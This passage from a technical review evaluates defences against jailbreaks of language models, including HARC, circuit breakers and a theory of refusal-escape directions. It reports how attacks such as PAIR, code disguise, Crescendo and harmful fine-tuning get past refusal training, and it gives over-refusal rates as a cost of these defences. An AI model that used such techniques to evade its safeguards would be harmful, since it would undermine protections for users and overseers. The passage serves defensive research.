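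HARC also reduced the average score across four attacks in larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5 72B. Over-refusal rose more than it did in the smaller models. Refusals on CoCoNot increased from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen.

### Why code disguise barely improved

HARC lowered the code-disguise score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen2.5 7B. Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts produce almost no harmfulness or refusal signal, so training has little to amplify and the loss provides almost no gradient for changing the model.

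The first part is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from the formula. For a unit direction $v$, the gradient of the cosine similarity is

$$\nabla_h \cos(h, v) = \frac{v - \cos(h, v)\,\hat{h}}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad \big\lVert \nabla_h \cos(h, v) \big\rVert = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(h, v)}}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

For an activation of a given length, this is largest when $h$ and $v$ are at right angles, as they are for the code-disguise prompts. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained none of the tested code-disguise prompts, and what the model learned from plain requests did not carry over well to them.

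The researchers suggest including such prompts when computing the directions, which might help. Training on them might help more, but it would make HARC more like ordinary training against known attacks. HARC reads the answer as well as the prompt, which was supposed to catch this kind of attack, yet in both small models the full method did worse on code disguise than either margin loss alone. This may be because the target answers for harmful training requests are refusals, so the answer loss may be applied to little harmful text.

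The larger Llama model improved much more, from 0.688 to 0.242. This may be because it recognises disguised requests better, although its high starting score also left more room to improve.

### Attackers who adapt or retrain the model

Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how HARC works. They leave this separate threat to future work, but say it needs study before anyone makes strong claims about deployment. Even their PAIR prompts came from a published set and could not be revised after HARC refused them, so a live attack might score higher than the reported 0.060 on Llama.

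Similar defences have looked weaker under closer testing. An adapted attack on JBShield had a reported success rate of 0%, but Derya and Sunar's stronger one had a higher rate. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) challenges the original robustness claims for circuit breakers.

HARC is easier to defeat for an attacker who can retrain the model. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples returned the HARC version of Llama to its original behaviour, roughly as quickly as it undid plain refusal training. Circuit breakers remained partly effective until about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues suggest that HARC is easier to undo because it changes a smaller part of the activations, which they also give as the reason it has little effect on general ability. Zhao and colleagues found that harm scores hardly changed after this kind of fine-tuning, so the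 attack may break the link between recognising harm and refusing while leaving the recognition intact.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Zou and colleagues limited their claims for circuit breakers to single-turn conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breakers against Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually moves towards a harmful request. They ran up to 20 automated attacks for each of ten requests. Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B and 64.2% against the original.

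To find out why, they examined five successful attacks carried out by hand. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation they included, so any change in the answer's activations had to come from the context. A probe trained on single-turn examples classified each token of the answer as harmful or benign. As they included more earlier turns, the share of tokens classified as harmful usually fell, often sharply after the first additional turn. Replacing the conversation with a direct request raised that share again.

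This would explain why circuit breakers failed. They learned to disrupt activations that resemble those of harmful single-turn answers, but after a gradual conversation the same words no longer produce such activations. Presenting the whole conversation as one user message made almost no difference, so the content of the context seems to matter more than its division into turns. Hiding the model's earlier answers raised the harmful share in some cases but had little effect in others.

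The probe may have detected some other difference between short prompts and long conversations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. It was more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples, but that doesn't show that it measures harm in long conversations. The study also includes no failed attacks for comparison.

HARC may also be vulnerable to gradual conversations, because its answer loss relies on the model recognising harm as it writes. That recognition returned strongly under DAN and PAIR, but the Crescendo results suggest that a gradual conversation can suppress it. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC on such conversations.

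### Refusal-escape directions

HARC is designed to make a model refuse when it recognises harm. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) ask in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* whether a model could do this perfectly. They treat a prompt as a matrix of numbers $X$ that an attacker can change gradually, and look for small changes that reduce refusal without changing the model's interpretation of harm. They call these refusal-escape directions.

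Suppose a prompt had only two adjustable numbers, and only the first affected how harmful the model considered it. If refusal depended on both, an attacker could change the second to weaken refusal without making the request seem less harmful. This escape direction would not exist if refusal depended only on the first number.

For a direction $y$ in the model's final activations that separates answering from refusing, the corresponding escape direction is

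$$R_y(X) = P_{U(X)^\perp}\big(J(X)^{\top} y\big)$$

The Jacobian $J(X)$ describes how small changes to the prompt affect the final activations, so $J(X)^{\top}y$ is the change that moves the activations most strongly along $y$. The projection $P$ removes any part of that change in $U(X)$, the set of directions that alter the perceived harm. This requires the paper's first assumption, that such a set exists around every harmful prompt considered and captures the effect of small changes.

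Chen and colleagues prove that the escape direction is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. The contributions from normalisation, residual connections and the final mismatch between harm and refusal disappear only under strict conditions. Removing all escape directions therefore constrains the attention and MLP modules, which must also produce useful answers to harmless prompts.

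The main theorem concerns that conflict. Let $E$ be the function these modules compute, $E_h$ the function needed to remove every escape direction near harmful prompts, and $E_b$ the function needed to preserve the desired behaviour near harmless ones. The second assumption is that these functions are real-analytic on a connected region containing both kinds of prompt. Two such functions that agree on any open part of the region agree on all of it, so if $E = E_h$ near harmful prompts, then $E = E_h$ near harmless ones too. But preserving the desired behaviour there requires $E = E_b$, so a model can meet both requirements exactly only if $E_h$ and $E_b$ are the same function.

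The paper does not prove that the two functions differ in any real model, though Chen and colleagues consider it likely. The theorem also rules out only exact success, so a model could behave almost perfectly in both regions without violating it. For example, the function $1/(1+e^{-100x})$ is real-analytic, yet it is below 0.00005 when $x$ is less than −0.1 and above 0.9999 when $x$ is greater than 0.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing escape directions below some threshold may be enough in practice.

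Their experiments used five attacks on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. Escape directions accounted for nearly all of the measured shift from refusing to answering, but much of this result follows from how the researchers defined harm. They took the harm-sensitive direction from the original request and set it to zero at any token position the jailbreak added. If an attack only adds tokens, every change is outside the harm-sensitive direction by definition, so escape directions account for exactly 100% of the shift. An independent measure of harm, which the researchers recommend for future work, would provide a real test.

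HARC's results do not contradict the theorem, because the theorem rules out only perfect solutions and some attacks still succeeded. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model shows that a model can become much more robust while losing little usefulness. The extra refusals in the larger models could reflect a practical trade-off between the two, or could result from the choice of training data or loss weights.

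The theory also covers only some of the attacks in HARC's map, because an escape direction must leave perceived harm unchanged. In Llama, the persona prompt meets this condition. PAIR and code disguise lowered the harmfulness signal, so a model with no escape directions could still be vulnerable to them.
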